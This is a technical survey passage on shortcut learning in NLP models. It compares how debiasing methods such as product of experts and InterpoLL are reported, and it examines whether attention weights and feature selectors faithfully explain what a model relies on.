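Papers can report different accuracy losses for the same debiasing method. A 2023 paper on soft labels by He and colleagues and a paper by Li and colleagues both copied their results for product of experts from earlier papers. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) included the method in a five-run comparison. All three papers list BERT-base at 62.4% on HANS before debiasing.

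| Where the figures appear | MNLI, before and after (%) | HANS after (%) | Break-even share of inputs like HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, 2023 | 84.5, 84.2 | 64.6 | 12% |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | 84.5, 80.7 | 68.5 | 38% |
| Korakakis and colleagues, 2025 | 84.9, 83.8 | 69.7 | 13% |

The second row comes from a paper on unknown biases. That paper used an undertrained model to detect the shortcut, so the row may describe a different version of the method. Either copied table could easily mislead a reader about how product of experts compares with a new method. Rerunning every method from the same baseline avoids this problem.

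A fair report also gives the variation between runs. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, the HANS score for product of experts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a lead of two or three points in a single run is weak evidence of a better method. Li and colleagues report that their method left MNLI accuracy at 84.5% and raised HANS from 62.4% to 68.6%, but they don't give the variation between runs.

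A method's reported results also depend on how the researchers chose its settings. Learned-mixin's 3.8-point loss on MNLI, for example, may be due more to its untuned default penalty than to the method itself. Tuning on the challenge set, however, makes a method look better than a developer without that set could expect.

Papers should report accuracy on the original test set separately from accuracy on a test set designed to expose the shortcut. The 2023 soft-label paper also averages the two, which makes its method look like an improvement on MNLI and HANS (from 73.5 to 74.7). But the method lost 3.3 points on MNLI and gained 5.7 on HANS, so it improves overall accuracy only if at least 37% of the inputs resemble HANS. On FEVER, the same method improved both kinds of accuracy, so it helps whatever the mix of inputs.

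Finally, removing one shortcut can change a model's reliance on others. Training BERT using DRiFt with a hypothesis-only model raised its F1 on HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap sentences from 7.8 to 79.8, although the hypothesis-only model had no information about overlap. Khani and Liang found an effect in the other direction when they removed hair colour from a model that predicted lipstick and also used earrings. Its accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

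A general out-of-distribution score is a poor substitute for testing specific shortcuts. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models by their accuracy on several datasets and by their reliance on five known shortcuts. Accuracy on SQuAD, their training dataset, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with low reliance on shortcuts. The correlations for two of the out-of-distribution datasets, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, were only 0.25 and 0.09. One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts. A model trained on SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as heavily as one trained on SQuAD.

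### Recent comparisons and larger models

Korakakis and colleagues compared ten debiasing methods on BERT-base, including their own, InterpoLL. For each example that a weak model gets right, InterpoLL takes an example from the same class that the weak model gets wrong and mixes its internal representation into that of the first. The table gives averages over MNLI, FEVER and QQP for some of the methods. The stress tests check for other weaknesses, such as sensitivity to added phrases.

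| Method | Ordinary data (%) | Challenge sets (%) | Stress tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.8 | 50.7 | 63.1 |
| Product of experts | 86.5 | 61.0 | 63.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 87.2 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| JTT | 86.8 | 62.2 | 64.2 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 63.2 | 64.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 87.0 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Product of experts with a weak-model detector | 85.9 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
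| InterpoLL | 87.4 | 67.1 | 68.9 |

Every method lost 0.4 to 2.4 points of accuracy on ordinary data and gained at least 10 points on the challenge sets. Except for InterpoLL, the methods that need no information about the shortcut lost the most accuracy on ordinary data. The nine older methods gained at most 1.6 points on the stress tests, so most of their benefit was specific to the challenge sets.

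The loss in accuracy can be much larger on other data. On a collection of tweets labelled for abuse, product of experts lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 69.5% but raised accuracy on the minority examples, where the shortcut fails, from 35.6% to 53.1%. InterpoLL reached 78.8% on average and 61.2% on the minority examples.

InterpoLL's results are promising but need independent confirmation. Korakakis and colleagues also report that mislabelling 5% of the training data cut ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.9% to 41.8%. This drop is surprisingly large for so little noise, and it raises doubts about at least that part of the experiments.

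Larger models should lose less accuracy from debiasing if they are better at using the real evidence. They do seem to need debiasing less. With ordinary training, HANS accuracy was 62.4% for BERT-base, 73.8% for BERT-large and 78.9% for T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. InterpoLL added 13.2, 4.4 and 5.6 points respectively. But this comparison covers only out-of-distribution accuracy, so it doesn't show whether larger models also lose less accuracy on ordinary data.

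Some newer evidence comes from reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses linear probes to cancel these models' biases towards answer length, answer position, hedging and stated confidence, and reports how the models then performed on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models. This method adjusts a trained model without changing its training loss.

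| Reward model | Before (%) | After removing all four biases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 69.8 | 68.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 89.4 | 88.9 |

Larger models did not always lose less accuracy. The larger Qwen model lost none and the smaller one lost 1.7 points, but one of the two Llama models with 8 billion parameters lost more than the smaller Qwen model. Most of the reward models had already been trained against length bias, so the probes had less of it to remove.

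## Training attention so that its weights can be trusted

Ordinary training rewards a network for predicting the right label but does not directly reward attention weights that show how it made the prediction. Several groups have changed the training to make the weights better explanations. The weights may then look right while the model still relies on the same features as before, so each method needs a check that does not depend on the weights.

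### When the weights carry the label

Suppose an attention layer puts all its weight on the first word of every positive review and on the last word of every negative one. Later layers can predict the label from the position of the weight, whatever the words are. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls this a combinatorial shortcut. It can arise because the attention layer computes its weights from the whole review, so they can already reflect the label.

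If the layer adds up the weighted vectors, the sum does not record their positions. But Bai and colleagues argue that the shortcut is still possible because the words at the start of a review tend to differ from those at the end, and many models add position information to each word's vector.

To show the effect, they trained classifiers on IMDB film reviews and added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The network computed its attention weights from the whole review but could assign them only to the review's first five words and the four added tokens. It then either added up the weighted vectors (simple pooling) or passed them to a recurrent network, which takes account of their order. The table shows the share of attention on each token in the training data, averaged over ten runs.

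| After attention | Reviews | "A" (%) | "B" (%) | "C" (%) | "D" (%) | All four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Positive | 68.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 68.3 |
| Pooling | Negative | 0.1 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 18.5 | 93.5 |
| Recurrent network | Positive | 16.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 17.0 |
| Recurrent network | Negative | 1.3 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 13.3 | 85.2 |

Spreading attention evenly over the nine available tokens would put 44% on the four meaningless ones. The clearest sign of the shortcut is that, with pooling, weight on "A" means a positive review and weight on the other three meaningless tokens means a negative one. The choice of "A" was the same from run to run, probably because its word vector, which training kept fixed, is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors of the other three are slightly closer to "bad".

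An erasure test at the attention layer would probably not expose this shortcut. In the positive reviews, the later layers depend on the vector for "A", so removing it should change the output greatly, and attention would pass the test. But "A" occurs in every review, so it cannot be the reason that a particular review is positive. That reason is in the words the network used to compute the weights.

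The experiment's design made the shortcut very likely. The first five words of a long review are seldom enough to judge it, so passing the label through the attention weights was almost the only way to fit the training data. The experiment therefore shows that combinatorial shortcuts can occur, but not how common they are when attention can reach every word.

### Weighting examples by their attention pattern

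Bai and colleagues compare the problem to a badly designed medical study. Uranium miners may live as long as other people because strong people become miners, so a naive comparison would make mining look harmless. The later layers receive attention patterns that the attention layer selected for particular reviews, rather than patterns assigned at random, so they can learn to use the selection itself as evidence.

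One remedy is to reweight the training examples until the attention pattern, or mask, no longer predicts the label. Let $P$ be the actual distribution of texts $x$, labels $y$ and masks $m$ during training, and $Q$ an ideal one in which the mask carries no information about the label. Multiplying each example's loss by $Q(x,y,m)/P(x,y,m)$ gives the average loss under $Q$. To make this ratio computable, Bai and colleagues need four assumptions:

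- Under $Q$, the label and the mask are independent.
- Each label is as common under $Q$ as under $P$, and so is each mask.
- Among examples with the same label and mask, the texts have the same distribution under both.
- Every combination of label and mask that occurs under $Q$ also occurs under $P$.

The third assumption removes the text from the ratio, and the first two do the rest:

$$w=\frac{Q(x,y,m)}{P(x,y,m)}=\frac{Q(y,m)}{P(y,m)}=\frac{P(y)\,P(m)}{P(y\mid m)\,P(m)}=\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid m)}$$

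Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of those with a certain mask are.

| Reviews with the mask | Number | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 | 50 |
| Negative | 10 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 50 |

After weighting, the mask no longer helps predict the label. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, as it does when developers reweight examples to balance single words. The 100 reviews provide an effective sample of only 36. If 99% of the reviews with the mask were positive, the weights would be 0.505 and 50, and the effective sample would be about four.

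The method fails if the mask completely determines the label. All 100 reviews with that mask are then positive, and each gets a weight of 0.5. There are no negative reviews with that mask to receive a larger weight, so the mask predicts the label just as well as before. This breaks the fourth assumption and is the strongest form of the combinatorial shortcut. The weights can therefore help only if they take effect before the mask completely determines the label.

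Bai and colleagues train an extra classifier alongside the main network to estimate $P(y\mid m)$, updating the two in turn. They warn that this may need careful tuning because the masks, and therefore the right weights, keep changing during training.

The third assumption is also doubtful. The attention layer computes the mask from the text, so reviews that receive a given mask probably differ from other reviews with the same label. Ideally, the mask would be independent of both the text and the label, but Bai and colleagues consider that intractable and settle for independence from the label.

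### Training on random masks first

Their other remedy resembles a randomised trial more closely. They first give every example a random mask and train only the layers after attention. Because the masks are random, these layers cannot learn to predict a label from them. They then freeze those layers, replace the random masks with an attention layer, and train only that layer. The attention layer can lower the loss only by highlighting items that the frozen layers already use as evidence.

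Bai and colleagues tried both remedies on the reviews with four meaningless tokens. The figures are the total share of attention on those tokens.

| Training | Pooling, positive (%) | Pooling, negative (%) | Recurrent, positive (%) | Recurrent, negative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3 | 93.5 | 17.0 | 85.2 |
| Weighting | 6.5 | 6.7 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Random masks first | 6.9 | 20.6 | 2.6 | 15.7 |

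Weighting made the meaningless tokens' total share of attention almost equal in the two classes. With the recurrent network, that share no longer indicated the label, but it was still about a fifth, and slightly higher in positive reviews than after ordinary training, so a heat map would still show attention on these tokens.

Random masks reduced the totals but left a gap between the classes. With pooling, "C" alone received 20.2% of the attention in negative reviews and 2.3% in positive ones, possibly because the new attention layer still takes the whole review as input. If a negative review opens with five favourable words, the layer can lower the loss by attending to a neutral token instead.

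Bai and colleagues report where the attention went in this experiment but not the classifiers' accuracy. Blocking the shortcut should have lowered accuracy on the training data, since five words and four meaningless tokens contain so little evidence. A drop would have confirmed that the classifiers had lost a source of information, which the attention weights alone cannot show.

### Using attention to explain another model

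The same problem affects L2X, a 2018 method that explains an existing classifier. L2X trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector picks a fixed number of words or pixels from each input, which amounts to attention with weights of 0 or 1, and the predictor is trained to reproduce the classifier's output from that selection. Bai and colleagues also gave the selector the classifier's output, so that it could select the evidence behind that particular output.

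The measure of success was post-hoc accuracy, which is how often the original classifier gives the same answer when everything the selector did not pick is blanked out. All four tasks had two classes, and the classifiers were small convolutional networks. The selector picked 10 words for IMDB, 5 words for Yelp reviews, 25 pixels for MNIST (handwritten 3s and 8s) and 64 pixels for Fashion-MNIST (pullovers and shirts).

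| Method | IMDB (%) | Yelp (%) | MNIST (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 89.2 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 77.3 |
| L2X given the classifier's output | 48.8 | 77.8 | 94.9 | 85.3 |
| The same, with weighting | 94.3 | 87.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| The same, with random masks first | 97.1 | 99.0 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| AIL, a 2020 method | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 |

When the selector was given the output, it did no better than guessing on IMDB. It often picked words such as "and", or rare words that the classifier treats as unknown. Such words work well as a code for passing the answer to the predictor, but they carry no useful information for the original classifier.

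Weighting improved on that selector in all four tasks, although on Yelp it only brought the score back to about the level of plain L2X. On text, starting with random masks worked better than weighting, but on MNIST it cut post-hoc accuracy from 94.9% to 66.3%. Bai and colleagues suggest that a few random words often reveal a review's sentiment, while a few random pixels seldom reveal a digit. There are about $10^{47}$ ways to choose 25 pixels from an MNIST image, and nearly all are useless, so the predictor learns little from random examples. Starting with random masks did better on Fashion-MNIST, where the items are more consistently aligned.

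AIL had the best score in three of the four tasks. It uses the classifier's gradients, which the other methods in the table do not, and trains the selector so that the parts it leaves out predict the answer badly. Bai and colleagues object that this training can distort the selection. Suppose a review contains two words that express one strong reason and two that express a weaker, separate reason. A selector limited to two words may pick both words for the strong reason because that leaves little evidence behind, even though one word for each reason would have explained more.

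### Whether post-hoc accuracy can be trusted

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a selector trained together with its predictor can be badly misleading. They prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected features uses at most one feature per input, because the position of that feature is enough to identify the class. On MNIST with all ten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel because the selector recognised the digit and the predictor learned which pixel stood for which digit.

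To detect this, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of staying visible. EVAL-X never sees the selector's choices in training, so it cannot learn a code. Given only the single pixel L2X selects for each image, EVAL-X scored 11.4%, about the same as guessing. The exact figure may not mean much, because EVAL-X almost never saw images with only one visible pixel in training, but nobody could identify a digit from one pixel. Their own method, REAL-X, also trains its predictor on random masks, much like the remedy by Bai and colleagues. REAL-X's selections scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

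This objection does not apply directly to the post-hoc accuracies reported by Bai and colleagues, because the original classifier does the scoring. It was trained before the selector existed, so it could not have learned the selector's code. The 48.8% accuracy on IMDB suggests that the measure detects codes quite well.

Jethani and colleagues object to post-hoc accuracy for a different reason, the usual one given against erasure tests. They argue that blanking out most of an input makes it unlike anything the classifier was trained on. That objection does apply here.

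Post-hoc accuracy is also lenient, because it only measures whether the prediction stays the same. In the toy film-review classifier, "superb" has a value of 0.1 and "Gazette" has 2. Either word alone gives a positive output, so a selector that picked "superb" would score as well on this review as one that picked "Gazette", even though the newspaper's name drives the prediction. A method could therefore have a post-hoc accuracy near 100% and still miss a shortcut whenever the real evidence supports the same answer.

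Giving the selector the answer makes the measure even more lenient. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation computed from the true label can leak it by hiding features that support other classes, so that a few selected features predict the label better than the whole input does. The selector used by Bai and colleagues receives the classifier's output instead of the true label, a case that *Don't be fooled* treats separately, but something similar could happen. If the classifier calls a mixed review positive, the selector can leave out every complaint. The selected words would then support the classifier's answer but make the review look much less mixed than it was.

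Selectors can also miss a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one feature determined which of two formulas produced the label. L2X selected that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X always did. L2X could omit it because the predictor could infer the formula from which other features were selected. A shortcut could stay hidden in the same way. If a classifier used a hospital's metal token to determine which part of an X-ray to examine, the selector might highlight lungs in every image and never the token.

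### Training attention on human rationales

If people mark the words that justify a label, a developer can train attention to highlight those words. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for sentences about how one party regards or affects another. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", their LSTM's attention landed on "Medicare", while the word that expresses the relation is "hurt". They added a term to the loss that pulls the model's attention $\hat A$ towards a human distribution $A$, which is spread evenly over the marked words:

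$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,\hat A)$$

If "hurt" is the only marked word, the KL divergence is $-\ln\hat A(\text{hurt})$. It is 3.0 when the word has 5% of the attention and 0.22 when it has 80%.

The experiments used two datasets: GFBF, which covers sentences in which one thing helps or harms another, and MPQA, which covers opinions in news text. When the model only had to choose the type of relation, training attention raised accuracy from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. About 100 marked examples were enough to achieve roughly half of the overall improvement.

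Zhong and colleagues checked faithfulness separately. They masked each word in turn to find the one whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, and counted how many words a person would have to check, in descending order of attention, before reaching it. On GFBF, training reduced the count from 8.5 to 2.0 when the model's prediction was right, and from 8.7 to 2.7 when it was wrong. On MPQA, the count was 17.0 even after training, and the words ranked above the most influential one received 69% of the attention.

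On GFBF, training therefore made attention a much better guide to what the model used. Accuracy also rose, so the model's predictions changed too. Because the check compares attention with the most influential word in the same model, a closer match could mean either that attention moved to a word the model already relied on or that the model came to rely on a different word.

On MPQA, the explanation improved mainly in appearance. Crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained attention in 18.0%; the rest were ties. A developer who looked at the accuracy and the heat maps would have seen both improve, and could easily have missed that the weights were still a poor guide to what drove the model's predictions.

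Zhong and colleagues suspect that the marked passages in MPQA were too long. These passages averaged more than four words, compared with fewer than two in GFBF, and included words that the model may not need, such as "over" in "dissatisfaction over". Long passages also make the check less reliable, because redundant words weaken any test that removes one word at a time.

### Human explanations and the hypothesis shortcut

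Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied the idea to BERT and SNLI, where models can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. They used explanations that crowd workers had written for SNLI's labels. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the explanation is that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims. "Dog" occurs in both sentences, so the target splits the attention equally among "dog" and "swims" in the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis.

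The supervised weights are those from BERT's classification token, whose final vector the model uses to predict the label, to the other tokens in the last layer. If $a_{h,i}$ is head $h$'s weight on token $i$ and $d_i$ is the target, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i\left(a_{h,i}-d_i\right)^2$$

Supervising three of the layer's 12 heads worked best, perhaps because the others could then keep their own functions. These are averages over 25 training runs:

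| Test set | Ordinary BERT (%) | Supervised attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 |
| SNLI's hard examples | 79.36 | 80.15 |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as its training set | 72.28 | 73.19 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 72.52 | 73.36 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 |

Unlike most debiasing methods, this one raised accuracy on ordinary data as well as on most of the challenge sets. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence, accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.50%, below ordinary training. The benefit therefore came from the words people had chosen, not simply from adding a loss term. On DeBERTa, a stronger model, the gain on SNLI was only 0.1 points.

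Attention changed far more than these scores did. The premise and the separator after it received 22.9% of the last layer's attention in ordinary BERT and 50.9% when all 12 heads were supervised. Attention to the premise also rose in the layer below, from 31.1% to about 54%, though that layer had no targets of its own. The rise in the lower layer is better evidence of a change inside the model than the shift in the supervised layer, which the loss trained directly.

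Even so, accuracy on SNLI's hard examples rose by only 0.8 points, and HANS accuracy stayed close to the 50% that a model following the word-overlap rule would get. The model seems to have kept much of its reliance on shortcuts despite a large change in its attention. Stacey and colleagues describe the supervised model as more interpretable, but they did not test whether the highlighted words drove its predictions. Testing both models without the premise would have been a simple check.

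The dog example shows why we cannot answer this question from heat maps. "Sleeping" is real evidence because it conflicts with "swims", but it is also one of SNLI's shortcut words for contradiction. A model that compares the two words and a model that uses only "sleeping" could both put a quarter of their attention on "sleeping", and people would find both maps sensible. Pruthi and others showed in 2020 that a model can also be trained to put little attention on a feature it still uses.

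### Training on explanations in vision

Image researchers have trained models using other kinds of explanation. One approach penalises a classifier when its explanation highlights the background. This usually requires someone to outline the object in every training image, and it does not help when the shortcut is a feature of the object itself, such as its colour.

Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, instead train a student network to reproduce the explanations of a teacher that does not use the shortcut. The teacher could be a large model trained on very varied images, such as CLIP. The explanations are relevance maps, which divide the output score among the pixels. For a teacher's map $g^T$ and a student's map $g^S$, the loss is

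$$d(g^T,g^S)=\frac{\lVert g^T-g^S\rVert_1}{\sqrt{\lVert g^T\rVert_1\,\lVert g^S\rVert_1}}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. They compute it at several resolutions and take the average. Half of the time, the maps explain the teacher's top class, and otherwise a random other class, so the student also learns why the teacher rejects an answer.

The student can learn to classify without labels because the relevance scores add up to roughly the output score, so matching the teacher's relevance map also brings the student's output close to the teacher's. Suppose an image has two pixels, one for the object and one for the background, and the teacher gives them relevances of 3 and 1. A student with relevances of 1 and 3 has the same output of 4, so a loss that compared only outputs would be zero. The loss on explanations is 4/4 = 1, which pushes the student to use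 the object.

Bassi and colleagues report that their method reached 98.2% out-of-distribution accuracy on a version of MNIST with coloured digits. Training the student to match the teacher's internal features gave 92.1%, and invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that works across different groups of training data, gave 60.2%. On COCO-on-Places, which combines objects with new backgrounds, their method's accuracy was 4.4 points lower out of distribution than in distribution, compared with gaps of 15.1 and 52.1 points for the other two methods.

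These scores are good evidence that the students relied on different features, because accuracy on shifted data does not depend on the maps used in training. The attention-supervision results for BERT include the same kind of evidence, but the gains were much smaller. The method needs a teacher that already avoids the shortcut, because a teacher that relied on the background would pass that reliance on to its students.

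The choice of explanation method also matters. Grad-CAM and similar maps describe a late layer of the network, so they are useful only if each position in that layer mostly carries information from the same place in the image. Bassi and colleagues cite evidence that networks easily learn to violate this assumption when training optimises such maps. For example, a network could move information about the background to the object's position, so that the map highlights the object while the prediction still depends on the background. Relevance maps that trace the prediction back to the pixels do not rely on this assumption.

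Supervised attention in a language model has the same weakness, because each layer mixes information from different tokens. A developer could train the last layer to attend only to "superb", but earlier layers could still copy information about the newspaper's name into that position.

### Whether debiasing moves attention

Debiasing through the data or the loss does not train attention directly. If attention still moved off the shortcut, that shift would be more informative than one produced by training attention to do so. No well-known work, including work from 2025 and 2026, has measured whether this happens.

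The nearest recent evidence is a single example in a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, who debiased BERT by masking suspected shortcut words during training. The premise was "sweeney we are flying low" and the hypothesis was "we are flying low to the ground". Before debiasing, the model got the label wrong, and "sweeney" stood out as the most important word. Afterwards, it got the label right, and importance was spread more evenly. Li and colleagues describe this as a change in attention, but their figure shows Integrated Gradients scores, which do not measure attention. One example cannot show how often such a change occurs.

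Attention may well stay on a shortcut that the model no longer uses. Suppose debiasing changed the value of "Gazette" in the toy classifier from 2 to 0 and changed nothing else. The name would add nothing to the output, but its attention weight would still be 0.3, so the heat map would look the same. Mendelson and Belinkov's probing results also suggest that attention could stay on the shortcut, since debiasing usually made shortcut features easier to extract from BERT's vectors.

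Planted shortcuts would make the question easy to test. A researcher could add a token that predicts the label to the training data, train one model normally and another with a debiasing loss, and compare how much attention each model gives the token and how much removing it changes the predictions. If the debiased model still attended to the token but removing it no longer changed the predictions, the heat map would wrongly suggest that the repaired model still used the shortcut. If the attention disappeared but removing the token still changed the predictions, debiasing would have hidden the shortcut while the model continued to use it.
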